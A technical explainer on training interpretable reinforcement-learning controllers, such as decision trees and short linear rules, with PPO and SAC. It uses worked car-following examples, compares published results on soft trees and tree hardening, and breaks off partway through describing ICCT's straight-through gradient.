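# Interpretable Policies for Robots and Continuous Control, Trained by Gradient-Based Reinforcement Learning

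## Learned controllers and what makes one interpretable

Reinforcement learning trains a controller by trial and error. The controller acts and receives a numerical score, and an algorithm adjusts it to make higher scores more likely. Engineers have trained walking robots, robotic hands and simulated cars this way, usually with a neural network as the controller. Such a network contains thousands of numbers or more, and nobody can tell by reading them what the machine will do next. An interpretable controller does the same job in a form that a person can follow, such as a small decision tree, a linear rule with few terms, or a short formula. Researchers now train these forms with the same gradient-based algorithms they use for neural networks, but the way those algorithms work makes this difficult.

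Take a car that sets its own acceleration behind another vehicle. Ten times a second it measures its speed $v$ and the gap ahead $g$, which together make up the state, $s=(v,g)$. The acceleration is the action $a$. It can take any real value within the limits of engine and brakes, which makes this a problem of continuous control. After each action comes a reward $r$, a number whose formula the designers choose: say, a little for every metre covered and a large deduction for a collision. The return adds the rewards up over a drive,

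$$R=\sum_{t=0}^{T}\gamma^{t}r_t,$$

where $t$ counts the time steps, $T$ is the last one, and the discount factor $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. With $\gamma=0.99$, a reward ten seconds away counts for about 37% of an immediate one. The policy, written $\pi$, is the rule that takes the car from state to action, and training is a search for the policy with the highest expected return.

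Textbooks call this arrangement a Markov decision process, which assumes that the next state depends only on the present state and action. The car does not fully meet this assumption, because its state omits the speed of the vehicle ahead. In *Soft Actor-Critic Algorithms and Applications*, Haarnoja, Zhou and colleagues (2018) had the same problem with a small four-legged robot, where delays and ground contacts broke the assumption. They added the past five observations and actions to the state. This is a sensible fix, but each added input gives a reader of the policy one more thing to keep track of.

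A policy for the car could be as short as $a=k(g-2v)$, which aims at a two-second gap. With $k=0.1$, a speed of 20 metres per second and a gap of 30 metres, it gives $0.1\times(30-40)=-1$, so the car brakes gently, at one metre per second squared.

### Policy gradients

To learn whether harder braking would work better, the car has to try different accelerations in the same state. Training therefore uses a Gaussian policy. For each state $s$, the policy outputs a mean $\mu_\theta(s)$ and a spread $\sigma$, and the car draws its acceleration at random from the bell curve with that mean and spread. The symbol $\theta$ stands for all the adjustable numbers in the policy. Here $\sigma$ is fixed at 0.5, so the only adjustable number is $k$.

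Which way should $\theta$ move? Differentiating the return directly would mean differentiating through the physics of the road and the habits of another driver, for which there may be no equations. The Harvard lecture notes *Chapter 3 Policy Gradient Methods* prove the result that avoids this. The probability of a whole drive is a product: the probability of the starting state, the policy's probability for each action, and the probability of each next state given that action. A logarithm turns the product into a sum, and only the policy's terms contain $\theta$, so the physics drops out on differentiation. In the form most common in practice, the estimate that remains is

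$$\hat g=\hat{\mathbb{E}}_t\big[\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(a_t\mid s_t)\,\hat A_t\big].$$

Here $\hat g$ is the estimated direction of steepest improvement, $\hat{\mathbb{E}}_t$ is an average over recorded time steps, and $\pi_\theta(a_t\mid s_t)$ is the policy's probability density for the action taken. The advantage $\hat A_t$ estimates how much better the result of that action was than the policy's average result from the same state.

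Suppose that in the state above, where the mean is $-1$, the car draws $-1.6$ and does better than expected, with $\hat A=0.5$. For a Gaussian, the log density changes with the mean at the rate $(a-\mu)/\sigma^2=-0.6/0.25=-2.4$. The mean changes with $k$ at the rate $g-2v=-10$. The product of these rates is 24, so a step of size 0.001 raises $k$ by $0.001\times24\times0.5=0.012$, and the mean in that state moves from $-1$ to $-1.12$. If the advantage were $-0.5$ instead, $k$ would drop by the same amount and the car would brake more softly next time.

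Single draws like this are noisy. When the Harvard notes apply the method to balancing a pole on a cart, averaging over batches of trials proves crucial for stable learning. *Lecture 6* of a Stanford course (Brunskill, 2026) also notes that following the gradient is guaranteed only to reach a local optimum, which may not be the best policy of a given form.

### PPO, SAC and the critic

Two refinements of this idea train most of the policies discussed later. Proximal policy optimization (PPO), from Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, takes several gradient steps on each batch of driving and guards against going too far. It maximises

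$$L(\theta)=\hat{\mathbb{E}}_t\Big[\min\big(\rho_t\hat A_t,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho_t,1-\epsilon,1+\epsilon)\,\hat A_t\big)\Big],\qquad \rho_t=\pi_\theta(a_t\mid s_t)\,\big/\,\pi_{\text{old}}(a_t\mid s_t).$$

The ratio $\rho_t$ is the density of the recorded action under the new parameters divided by its density under $\pi_{\text{old}}$, the policy that collected the data. The clip function holds the ratio between $1-\epsilon$ and $1+\epsilon$, with $\epsilon$ typically 0.2. Once a good action has become 20% more likely, making it more likely still does not increase the objective. The minimum makes the estimate pessimistic, because a bad action that has become more likely still counts in full. The single step in the car example multiplied the density of $-1.6$ by about 1.3, so under PPO that sample would contribute no further gradient. On seven simulated robot tasks, with scores scaled so that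 a random policy gets 0 and the best result is 1, Schulman and colleagues measured an average of 0.82 with clipping at 0.2 and $-0.39$ with no limit.

PPO is on-policy, meaning that it needs fresh data from the current policy for each round of updates. Soft actor-critic (SAC), the algorithm of Haarnoja and colleagues, is off-policy and reuses old experience from a store called a replay buffer. It also changes the goal. SAC maximises the expected sum of $r_t+\alpha\mathcal{H}$, where $\mathcal{H}$ is the entropy of the policy in the current state (how widely it spreads its actions) and the temperature $\alpha$ sets how much that spread is worth against reward. To get there it trains a function $Q_w(s,a)$, with its own parameters $w$, that estimates the return, entropy included, from taking action $a$ in state $s$ and following the policy afterwards. The policy's parameters then minimise

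$$J_\pi(\theta)=\mathbb{E}_{s\sim\mathcal{D},\,\xi\sim\mathcal{N}}\Big[\alpha\log\pi_\theta(a\mid s)-Q_w(s,a)\Big],\qquad a=f_\theta(\xi;s).$$

States $s$ come from the replay buffer $\mathcal{D}$, and the noise $\xi$ comes from a standard normal distribution $\mathcal{N}$. The function $f_\theta$ turns noise and state into an action; for the car, $f_\theta(\xi;s)=\mu_\theta(s)+\sigma\xi$. Writing the action this way lets the gradient pass through it. The slope of $Q_w$ in $a$ indicates whether braking slightly harder would raise the estimated return, and applying the chain rule through $f_\theta$ converts it into a slope in $k$. With SAC, the four-legged robot learned to walk from about two hours of real-world training, without simulation.

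Both methods therefore require a policy that is differentiable in its parameters, but it does not have to be a neural network. PPO uses $\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta$, and SAC uses both this gradient and $\nabla_\theta f_\theta$.

PPO and SAC also both train two functions together, an actor, which is the policy, and a critic, which estimates value and guides the actor's training. The critic is $Q_w$ in SAC and, in PPO, a function $V(s)$ that predicts the return from a state and supplies the baseline for $\hat A_t$. The critic is not needed after training, when the car uses only the mean action $\mu_\theta(s)$. Haarnoja and colleagues evaluated SAC with the mean action alone. *Interpretable Reinforcement Learning for Robotics and Continuous Control* (Paleja, Chen and colleagues, 2023) trains trees with SAC and likewise samples actions during training and takes the mean at run time.

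Hence the critic can be a neural network of any size while the actor stays small and readable. This suits many tasks, because a good action is often easier to describe than its consequences. For example, one line may be enough to say when a car should brake, but predicting the return of the whole drive means accounting for everything the car encounters later. The course notes *14 Policy Gradient Methods* point out that the policy is simpler to approximate in some problems and the value function in others, and that the form of the policy can be a way to build in prior knowledge. PPO allows the actor and critic to share network layers, which a readable actor rules out, though Schulman and colleagues kept the two separate anyway in their robot experiments. A person can inspect the finished rule but not the critic's estimates that shaped it, so the rule shows only indirectly why training produced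 it.

### What counts as readable

The standard definitions come from Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, who complained that papers called models interpretable without fixing a meaning. Two of his notions matter most for controllers. A model has simulatability if a person can take the input and the parameters and, in reasonable time, step through every calculation to the output. It has decomposability if each part, every input, parameter and calculation, admits an intuitive explanation. (His third notion, algorithmic transparency, concerns the training procedure: whether one can prove, for instance, that it converges to a unique solution.)

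The rule $a=k(g-2v)$ passes both tests. Schulman and colleagues used a multi-layer perceptron (MLP) with two hidden layers of 64 units as their policy. With the car's two inputs and one output, that network would have 4,417 weights and biases. A person with a calculator could work out its output, but not in a reasonable time, and no single weight has a meaning in terms of speed or distance.

Lipton did not consider trees and linear rules interpretable by nature, because a large enough linear model or a deep enough tree can be less transparent than a compact network. He also distinguished a model's size from the computation needed to use it once. A full binary tree of depth ten contains 1,023 tests but uses only ten of them for each decision. A person could trace one decision of such a controller and still have little idea what it does in other situations. This is why Xiong, Chumpitaz-Flores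 and colleagues (2025), in *SPOT*, call a tree policy simulatable and decomposable only when its depth or number of leaves is bounded. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) limits the depth of its decision trees for the same reason.

On Lipton's definitions, it seems a model can be simulatable without being decomposable, although the survey *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2019) treats every simulatable model as decomposable. Decomposability requires readable inputs, and a tree with three tests on unnamed features from an image network lacks them. A person can easily compute its output by hand without knowing what the tests mean. Even when the inputs are readable, a coefficient can mislead, because its sign may depend on which other features are present. In Lipton's example, the association between vaccination and flu risk can change sign when a model includes age.

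His analysis mainly concerned supervised learning, where the task ends once the model makes a prediction. A controller, however, acts again a tenth of a second later, in a state that its last action helped produce. If a controller is simulatable, a person can work out its action from the current state, but that alone does not let them predict where the car will be in a minute.

### Readable models or explanations afterwards

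A company could also deploy the neural network and explain it afterwards. Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, gave the best-known argument against doing this when the stakes are high. She uses "post-hoc explanation" to mean a second model that reproduces most of the first one's behaviour. If it reproduced all of it, the first model would be unnecessary, so the explanation must be wrong in some cases. If an explanation agrees with the network 90% of the time, the user doesn't know which 10% of cases it gets wrong.

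Even an explanation that matches a model's outputs may rely on different features. Rudin's example is COMPAS, a proprietary score that US courts use to predict reoffending. The news organisation ProPublica fitted a linear model to COMPAS scores, found that race mattered in the fitted model, and accused COMPAS of depending on race. Rudin answers that COMPAS may not use race at all, and that the link could arise because race correlates with age and criminal history. The same mistake is easy to make with the car. In ordinary traffic, speed and gap rise and fall together, so an explanation could attribute the braking to speed when the network responds only to the gap, and nobody would notice until a slow car came up close behind a lorry.

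Rudin also rejects the usual justification for opaque models, that interpretable ones perform worse. For structured data with meaningful features, she calls it a myth that interpretability necessarily reduces accuracy. In her own work on failures of New York's electrical grid, algorithms differed in performance by at most 1% on a fixed dataset, and larger gains came from reading the models and correcting the data. Speed and gap are structured, meaningful features in her sense, unlike camera pixels. But her evidence comes from prediction, so the claim still has to be tested for control.

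Lipton had already made much of the opposing case. Post-hoc explanations can convey useful information without revealing the mechanism, and they don't reduce performance. People explain their own decisions this way, quite possibly through a different process from the one that made them. He also warned against giving up predictive power merely to satisfy an institutional bias against new methods. But he cautioned that explanations optimised to sound plausible can mislead. In one of his examples, a reinforcement learning system trains a second model to produce the explanations human players had given, which need not describe what the agent does.

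Most of the disagreement disappears once the purpose of the explanation is specified. An engineer looking for a fault can get useful leads from an explanation that is right nine times in ten, since a wrong lead only wastes an afternoon. But for someone who must approve a car's braking in every state it may meet, the cases the explanation doesn't cover matter most. Paleja and colleagues put driving in this second category, arguing that an explanation valid near one state reveals too little about the others.

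*A Survey of Explainable Reinforcement Learning* (Saulières, 2026) counts 54 works that learn a readable policy directly and 34 that fit a readable surrogate to an opaque one. For decision trees, surrogates are more common, with 17 works compared with 10 that learn the tree directly.

### Why gradients cannot train an ordinary tree

Part of the reason is probably technical. Suppose the car's linear rule is replaced with the smallest possible tree, which accelerates at $-2$ if the gap is below $b=25$ metres and at $+0.5$ otherwise. The two numbers in the leaves have gradients because each shifts the mean action directly, but the threshold has no useful gradient. At a gap of 30 metres, the mean is $+0.5$ whether $b$ is 24, 25 or 26. The derivative of the mean with respect to $b$ is zero at every gap except exactly 25 metres, where the function jumps and has no derivative. PPO and SAC both multiply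 their learning signal by this zero derivative, so $b$ never changes, however badly the car drives. Choosing whether to test gap or speed is even harder to learn by gradient, because there are no intermediate options between the two.

The threshold still affects the return. If 25 metres is too late to brake, a larger $b$ would prevent collisions, and the expected return over many drives can change smoothly as $b$ changes. The gradient estimate leaves out this effect because its proof assumes a differentiable policy and swaps the order of differentiation and averaging, which is invalid when the policy jumps. Haarnoja and colleagues say that SAC works with any form of policy that can be evaluated for any state and action. A hard tree meets that condition, but the update still fails because it contains the derivative of $f_\theta$.

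One option is to search over trees without gradients. Xiong and colleagues do this with integer programming, but their formulation needs a finite list of states and known transition probabilities, and the car has neither. The alternative is to replace the hard threshold with a sigmoid, $y=1/(1+e^{-\beta(g-b)})$, which rises smoothly from 0 to 1 around $b$ and becomes a hard step as its steepness $\beta$ grows. A steeper sigmoid is closer to a test that a person can read, but its gradient vanishes at gaps away from $b$. At a gap of 30 metres and $b=25$, the slope with respect to $b$ has a size of about 0.024 when $\beta=0.1$, 0.007 when $\beta=1$, and roughly $2\times10^{-21}$ when $\beta=10$.

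## Soft decision trees and the loss from hardening them after training

At moderate steepness a sigmoid passes a usable gradient, and a soft decision tree has one at every node. Node $i$ computes

$$y_i=\frac{1}{1+\exp\big(-\beta_i(w_i^{\top}s-b_i)\big)},$$

where $w_i$ holds one weight for each feature of the state $s$, $b_i$ is the threshold and $\beta_i$ the steepness. An ordinary tree would pick one branch here. A soft tree follows both, giving the left branch a probability of $y_i$ and the right branch $1-y_i$. The probability of a leaf is the product of the branch probabilities on the path to it. A tree with node 1 at the root and nodes 2 and 3 below it therefore has four leaves with probabilities

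$$P_1=y_1y_2,\quad P_2=y_1(1-y_2),\quad P_3=(1-y_1)y_3,\quad P_4=(1-y_1)(1-y_3).$$

The leaf probabilities $P_\ell$ add up to 1. In continuous control, each leaf $\ell$ stores an action $c_\ell$, and the mean action is the weighted average $\mu=\sum_\ell P_\ell c_\ell$. The probabilities serve only as weights, and the tree doesn't choose branches at random. If the actions are discrete, each leaf stores a probability for every action, and the tree averages those instead.

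### A gradient through four leaves

Suppose the car from the earlier examples has such a tree. Node 1 tests whether the gap exceeds 25 metres, with a steepness of 0.1. Node 2 handles long gaps and tests whether the speed exceeds 25 metres per second. Node 3 handles short gaps and tests whether the speed exceeds 15 metres per second. Both speed tests have a steepness of 0.2. The four leaves store 0 (long gap, fast), $+1$ (long gap, slow), $-3$ (short gap, fast) and $-1$ (short gap, slow). At 20 metres per second with a gap of 30 metres, the nodes give $y_1=0.62$, $y_2=0.27$ and $y_3=0.73$. The leaf probabilities are about 0.17, 0.46, 0.28 and 0.10, and the mean action is $-0.47$.

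The car now draws an acceleration of $-1$ with a spread of $\sigma=0.5$, and this goes better than expected, with an advantage of $0.5$. The log density changes with the mean at the rate $(-1+0.47)/0.25=-2.1$. The rate at which the mean changes with the root's threshold is

$$\frac{\partial\mu}{\partial b_1}=-\beta_1y_1(1-y_1)\Big[\big(y_2c_1+(1-y_2)c_2\big)-\big(y_3c_3+(1-y_3)c_4\big)\Big].$$

The square bracket is the difference between the outputs of the two halves of the tree, $0.73-(-2.46)=3.19$. The factor in front of it is $-0.0235$, so each extra metre on the threshold lowers the mean by 0.075, whereas in a hard tree this derivative was zero. Multiplying the two rates by the advantage gives $(-2.1)\times(-0.075)\times0.5\approx0.08$. The product is positive, so training raises the threshold and the car starts to brake at longer gaps.

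Nodes deeper in the tree receive a weaker gradient signal. The gradient for $b_3$ contains the factor $1-y_1=0.38$, the probability of reaching node 3, and the gradient for a node deep in a tree contains a product of many such factors.

The choice of feature also becomes trainable. The root's weight on speed is zero in this example, but the derivative of the mean with respect to that weight is $0.0235\times3.19\times20\approx1.5$, so training can gradually bring speed into the gap test. But nothing keeps the other weights at zero either, and a trained soft tree usually uses every feature in every node.

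### The first soft-tree policies

Suárez and Lutsko trained trees of this kind on fixed datasets in 1999. Silva, Killian and colleagues (2020) applied them to reinforcement learning in *Optimization Methods for Interpretable Differentiable Decision Trees in Reinforcement Learning*, and first asked which family of algorithms suits them. In Q-learning, the main alternative to policy gradients, the tree predicts the return of each action and the agent takes the action with the highest prediction.

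Silva and colleagues compared policy gradients and Q-learning on a chain of four states. An episode ends at either end of the chain, and the two middle states give a reward of 1. The best policy moves right in state 2 and left in state 3, so a tree with a single node should have a threshold of 2.5. They set the leaves to their optimal values and computed the total update to the threshold over an episode, for every position of the threshold. Training can get stuck wherever that update is zero. With policy gradients, the update was zero at only one threshold for each starting state, 2.465 for state 2 and 2.535 for state 3, which average to 2.5. With Q-learning, it was zero at five thresholds, one of which was 2.5. This is likely because Q-learning reduces prediction error, and the errors on either side of a badly placed threshold can balance.

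This evidence is limited because it comes from a case with one node, one feature and leaves that already have the right values. It applies only to trees that serve as the value estimate, so it is not evidence against SAC, where the tree is only the actor.

Silva and colleagues then trained soft trees with PPO on four tasks with discrete actions: balancing a pole on a cart, landing a spacecraft, steering two drones towards simulated wildfires, and a small battle in the video game StarCraft II. They tried trees with 2 to 32 leaves and networks with 0 to 32 hidden layers, and reported the best of each. The soft tree and the network both reached the maximum of 500 on the pole task and averaged 6.6 in StarCraft. The tree scored higher on the lander (97.9 against 87.7) and on the wildfires ($-32.0$ against $-86.7$).

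The lander result overstates how well the tree compares with a network, because the best network in that sweep had no hidden layers. *Mitigating Information Loss in Tree-Based Reinforcement Learning via Direct Optimization* (Marton, Grams and colleagues, 2024) also used PPO on a lander task, and its MLP averaged 241 while its soft tree averaged $-124$.

### How the old procedure hardens a tree

A soft tree is difficult to read when every node uses every feature, so Silva and colleagues hardened theirs after training. In each node, their procedure keeps only the feature with the largest weight. It divides the threshold by that weight, so the node compares one raw feature with one number. It then makes the sigmoid infinitely steep, which turns it into a yes-or-no test. Finally, if the actions are discrete, each leaf keeps only its most probable action.

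The hardened wildfire policy shows why a readable tree is useful. Its tree never sends a drone south or east. The drones do well without those moves in the simulator, where fires always spread from the southeast to the northwest. But an engineer reading the tree can see at once that the drones could not follow a fire spreading southeast.

The conversion introduces two separate errors. A tree with one node and two leaves, $+3$ and $-3$, isolates the error that comes from the steep sigmoid. If the sigmoid's input is 0.2, then $y=0.55$ and the soft action is $3\times0.55-3\times0.45\approx0.30$. After hardening, the action is $+3$ because the input is above zero, which is ten times as strong. At an input of $-0.2$, the hardened action is $-3$. The controller therefore switches between $+3$ and $-3$ around zero, where it used to make small corrections.

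In fact the soft version of this policy was hardly a tree at all. Writing $z$ for the sigmoid's input, its output is

$$3y-3(1-y)=3\tanh(z/2),$$

which is close to $1.5z$ when $z$ is small. Since $z$ is a weighted sum of all the features, the policy amounts to a linear feedback rule with limits at $\pm3$, and engineers have long balanced poles with rules like that. Gradient training found a good controller by using the parts of the soft tree that hardening removes.

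Dropping features causes error even if the sigmoid stays soft. Suppose a node in the car's tree tests whether $g-2v$ is above zero, meaning that the gap is longer than two seconds. The weight with the largest magnitude is the $-2$ on speed, so hardening keeps speed and drops the gap. The test becomes $-2v>0$, which is false whenever the car moves forward. At 20 metres per second and a gap of 50 metres, the sigmoid's input is $+10$ in the full node and $-40$ in the reduced one.

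Changing the units does not fix the problem. With speed in kilometres per hour, the same node has a weight of $-0.56$ on speed, so the gap now has the largest weight and is the variable that hardening keeps. The test becomes $g>0$, which is true whenever there is any gap. The two soft trees behave identically, but hardening them produces opposite and equally useless tests.

### Measured losses

Three groups have scored the same kind of soft decision tree before and after hardening. Silva and colleagues trained it with PPO, as did Marton and colleagues. Paleja and colleagues adapted it to continuous actions, with a constant in each leaf, and trained it with SAC as a baseline for their own method.

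| Experiments | Task | Actions | Soft tree | Hardened tree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Silva and colleagues | Cart Pole | discrete | 500 | 499.5 |
| | Lunar Lander | discrete | 97.9 | −88 |
| | Wildfire Tracking | discrete | −32.0 | −36.4 |
| | StarCraft II | discrete | 6.6 | 4.2 |
| Paleja and colleagues | Inverted Pendulum | continuous | 1000 | 5 |
| | Lunar Lander | continuous | 226.4 | −451.6 |
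| | Lane Keeping | continuous | 464.7 | −43,526 |
| | Single-Lane Ring | continuous | 120.9 | 68.1 |
| | Multi-Lane Ring | continuous | 1248.0 | 664.5 |
| | Figure-8 | continuous | 1033.2 | 322.9 |
| Marton and colleagues | CartPole | discrete | 500 | 128 |
| | Acrobot | discrete | −89 | −205 |
| | LunarLander | discrete | −91 | −221 |
| | MountainCar | continuous | −4 | −10 |
| | Pendulum | continuous | −295 | −1343 |

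The score fell every time, and the worst drops came with continuous actions. Inverted Pendulum is similar to the two-leaf example above, with a throttle that runs from $-3$ to $+3$ and a soft tree with two leaves. The task gives one point for each time step that the pole stays up, so the hardened policy's score means that the pole fell after about five steps. In Lane Keeping, where the policy steers a car along a curving lane, the hardened score varied widely between training runs, with a standard error of 15,905, but the average was still far below any of the soft tree's scores.

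Paleja and colleagues also trained soft trees with a full linear formula in each leaf. After hardening, these trees can still vary their actions smoothly, whereas a tree with two constant leaves can only produce two actions. Yet they did little better, with scores falling from 1000 to 84 on Inverted Pendulum and from 469.7 to $-39,826$ on Lane Keeping. During training, the tree had always blended the leaves' outputs, so no leaf had to control the machine on its own. Hardening had also removed most of the features from the tests that chose between leaves.

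Hardening should reduce the score less when actions are discrete. A cart that can only be pushed left or right at full force already switches between two actions, so making the tree's choices definite need not change its behavior much. Silva and colleagues' tree lost almost nothing on the pole task, but Marton and colleagues' tree lost three quarters of its score on a task with the same maximum score, and when they used a different algorithm, A2C, the hardened tree scored 11. Tree size may explain some of this difference. The best soft tree for the pole task in Silva and colleagues' sweep had two leaves, whereas Marton and colleagues evaluated soft trees of depth 7, which have up to 127 nodes where hardening can send a state down the wrong branch.

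Marton and colleagues summarised the loss with Cohen's D, an effect size that divides the difference between two average scores by their standard deviation. Researchers usually call values above 0.8 large. Averaged over five tasks, hardened soft trees had an effect size of 3.126. Trees distilled from a neural network had similar effect sizes, 3.449 for depth 5 and 2.527 for depth 8. SYMPOL, their own method, which keeps the tree hard throughout training, had an effect size of $-0.019$.

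SYMPOL deploys the same tree that it trained, so it has no conversion loss, and its effect size only compares a validation score with a test score. On single tasks that effect size ranged from $-1.035$ to $0.468$, which gives a rough idea of the noise in these numbers. The average for hardened trees also covers a wide range, from 7.573 on Pendulum to 0.745 on MountainCar, where the soft tree had never learned the task and so had little performance to lose.

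Hardening can work when the tree is small and the task tolerates some error. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning-based Home Energy Management Systems using Differentiable Decision Trees* (2024) describes a controller for a home battery in a simulated Belgian household with solar panels. The controller picks one of five charging levels based on the hour's electricity price, the household's demand, its solar output and the battery's charge. The actor is a soft tree of depth 2 or 3, trained with DDPG, an off-policy actor-critic algorithm like SAC but without the entropy bonus. The paper adapts DDPG to discrete actions and makes the tree crisp at run time.

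Over five runs, the depth-2 tree averaged a daily cost of €3.47, compared with €3.34 for a neural policy and €4.70 for a commercial rule-based controller. One of the learned trees charges the battery only when price and demand are both low, a rule a homeowner could check. But some runs settled on worse policies, and some trees repeated a test on the same feature, which left one leaf that no state could reach. The designers suspect that small changes near the root disrupt everything below it. A mistake in this task costs a few cents and the controller can carry on, whereas a mistake in pole balancing can make the pole fall.

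### Attempts at repair

Further training after hardening does not always recover the lost performance. *DiPRL* (2026) reports this problem with an earlier method, π-PRL, whose policies are small programs. π-PRL trains a weighted mixture of many candidate programs, extracts the most likely one, and continues training it. Performance dropped suddenly at extraction, halfway through training, and never recovered. The extracted program had lost too many branches to express a good policy, and adjusting its remaining numbers could not restore them. Hardened trees are also difficult to train further because their thresholds no longer have useful gradients.

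Another option is to harden only the routing. *Interpretable Deep Reinforcement Learning for Element-level Bridge Life-cycle Optimization* (2026) describes "freezing" a soft tree whose sigmoids are already very steep into a hard tree of the same depth, in which each node still tests a weighted sum of all the features. This avoids the error from dropping features, and if the sigmoids are steep enough, replacing them with step functions adds little error. But a reader has to interpret a weighted sum at every node. Training also has to make the sigmoids that steep despite the vanishing gradient.

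### Staying soft with fewer features

Yang (2026), in *Improving the Intrinsic Interpretability of Differentiable Decision Trees through Euclidean Feature-Concentration Regularisation*, skips hardening and tries to make the soft tree itself easier to read. The method, EU-DDT, keeps the sigmoids and pushes each node to rely on few features. For node $i$ with $d$ features, it first turns the weights into shares and then measures how far the shares are from being equal:

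$$\rho_{ij}=\frac{|w_{ij}|}{\sum_k|w_{ik}|},\qquad C_i=\frac{\sum_j\rho_{ij}^2-1/d}{1-1/d}.$$

The full definition adds a tiny constant to each weight to avoid division by zero. The concentration $C_i$ is 0 when all features have equal shares and 1 when one feature has the entire share. The effective number of features is $1/\sum_j\rho_{ij}^2$.

In one of the soft trees Marton and colleagues trained for CartPole, the root has weights of $-1.14$ on cart position, $-0.30$ on cart velocity, $0.94$ on pole angle and $0.11$ on the pole's angular velocity. Their shares of the total absolute weight are 0.46, 0.12, 0.38 and 0.04, so $C_i$ is about 0.16 and the node uses 2.7 effective features. The old hardening procedure would keep only cart position and drop pole angle, although the task is to keep the pole upright.

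EU-DDT adds the penalty $\lambda(1-\bar C)$ to the training objective, where $\bar C$ is the average concentration over all nodes and $\lambda$ sets the penalty's strength. The standard L1 and L2 penalties sum the absolute or squared weights, so a tree can lower them by shrinking all its weights. Shrinking all of a node's weights by the same factor leaves its concentration $C_i$ unchanged, so the new penalty depends only on their relative sizes.

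Yang first tested this on two classification datasets, with five random seeds each. On chemical measurements of wines, the effective number of features per node fell from 8.94 to 1.54, and accuracy fell from 100% to 93.9%. On images of handwritten digits, the effective number of features per node fell from 45.28 to 9.06, and accuracy rose from 92.3% to 94.6%.

For reinforcement learning, Yang used the tree as the actor in PPO, with an MLP as the critic. On CartPole, with 8 leaves, concentration rose from 0.13 to 0.72 and the policy still succeeded (a return of at least 475) in every evaluation episode. The L1 penalty lowered the success rate to 90%, and the L2 penalty lowered it to 46.7%. On a small version of Pac-Man with 14 features, concentration rose from 0.04 to 0.72 and the effective number of features fell from 9.46 to 1.96. All four variants cleared the map every time.

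These figures come from one representative run per game. Yang ran only two seeds for each game, which Yang calls insufficient for statistical inference. Both games have discrete actions, so it is unknown whether the penalty would leave a good controller for a pendulum or a steering wheel, where soft trees seem to depend most on combining features. Yang also did not test the trees on people.

Routing stays soft even with perfect concentration. Every node in the four-leaf car tree above tests a single feature, so each has $C_i=1$. At 20 metres per second with a gap of 30 metres, following the more probable branch at each node leads to the leaf for a long gap and a low speed, which stores an acceleration of $+1$. But the car brakes at 0.47, an action that no leaf stores, because the two short-gap leaves hold large negative values and together carry 38% of the weight.

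To work out the actual action, the reader has to evaluate three sigmoids, multiply along four paths and add up the results. Marton and colleagues object to soft trees for the same reason. A person has to consider several paths at once, and can't read a leaf's value directly when its path probability scales it. At depth 7 the sum runs over 128 leaves. Yang suggests reducing each node to its top feature after training and checking whether the behaviour stays the same. A concentrated tree would certainly lose less in that step than a dense one, but hardening the routing can cause a separate loss. Each node in the car tree already uses only one feature, yet hardening the tree would still turn braking at 0.47 into accelerating at 1.

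## Training a tree that stays hard throughout

A tree that is hard throughout training needs no conversion afterwards, and its rewards during training come from the same yes-or-no tests that a person will later read. PPO and SAC need a gradient, though, and a hard test doesn't supply one. ICCT and SYMPOL therefore compute the action with the hard test, but compute the gradient as if the test were a smooth function. Bengio, Léonard and Courville described this technique, the straight-through gradient, for neural networks in 2013.

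Paleja, Niu and colleagues introduced the Interpretable Continuous Control Tree (ICCT) in *Learning Interpretable, High-Performing Policies for Autonomous Driving* (2022). Their longer 2023 paper uses the same algorithm.

### How ICCT chooses an action

An ICCT stores the same numbers as a soft tree. Each node has a weight for every feature, a threshold $b$ and a steepness $\beta$. At every time step, the tree turns the state into an action as follows:

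1. Each node keeps the feature whose weight has the largest absolute value and ignores the others.
2. The node computes its input, $u=\beta(w_ks_k-b)$, where $k$ is the feature it kept. If $u$ is positive, the left branch is active, and otherwise the right branch.
3. The active branches lead from the root to exactly one leaf.
4. The leaf's controller, a constant or a short linear formula, gives a mean action.
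5. During training, the policy draws its action from a bell curve around that mean, with a spread that the leaf stores. After training, it outputs the mean.

Paleja and colleagues illustrate the first two steps with a single node and a state of two features, $s=(2,3)$. The weights are $w=(2,1)$, and the threshold and the steepness are both 1. The first weight is larger, so the node ignores the second feature and computes $2\times2-1=3$. This is positive, so the state goes left. Dividing the threshold by the weight gives the form that a person would read, $s_1>0.5$. (If the weight were negative, the inequality would point the other way.)

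Silva and colleagues used these operations to harden a tree after training, but ICCT performs them at every step of training. In the earlier example, a node that tested $g-2v$ lost the gap $g$ in hardening because speed had the larger weight. An ICCT node with those weights would have tested speed alone from the start. The car would have driven badly and collected low rewards, so training could have corrected the choice. The choice of units still affects which weight is largest, and so where training starts.

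### The straight-through gradient

The first step picks the largest of several weights, and a small change in the weights usually leaves the pick unchanged. Its derivative is therefore zero, like that of the hard threshold. ICCT substitutes the derivative of a softmax, which turns the weights into positive shares that add up to 1:

$$p_j=\frac{e^{|w_j|}}{\sum_k e^{|w_k|}}.$$

The node then builds a selection vector $z$ from three terms:

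$$z=z_{\text{hard}}+p-\mathrm{stopgrad}(p).$$

The vector $z_{\text{hard}}$ has a 1 for the feature with the largest weight and a 0 for every other feature. The function stopgrad returns its argument unchanged, but the software treats the result as a constant when differentiating. In the forward pass, $p$ and $\mathrm{stopgrad}(p)$ cancel, so $z$ equals $z_{\text{hard}}$ and the node uses one feature. In the backward pass, only $p$ has a nonzero derivative, so the gradient is that of the softmax.

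In the example, the softmax of the weights is $p=(0.73,0.27)$ and the node's input is $u=z_1w_1s_1+z_2w_2s_2-b$. The node ignores the second feature, so the true derivative of $u$ with respect to $w_2$ is zero. The straight-through derivative is

$$\frac{\partial u}{\partial w_2}=z_2s_2+p_1p_2\,(w_2s_2-w_1s_1)=0+0.73\times0.27\times(3-4)\approx-0.197.$$

The bracket compares what the two features would contribute to the input, 3 from the second and 4 from the first. Shifting some of the selection to the second feature would lower the input slightly, hence the minus sign. If a lower input would have led to a better action, training raises $w_2$ and lowers $w_1$, whose derivative is about 2.2. If $w_2$ eventually exceeds $w_1$, the node switches to the second feature. The tree can therefore change a node's feature many times during training, whereas a soft tree hardened after training has its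 features chosen only once, without testing that choice against the reward.

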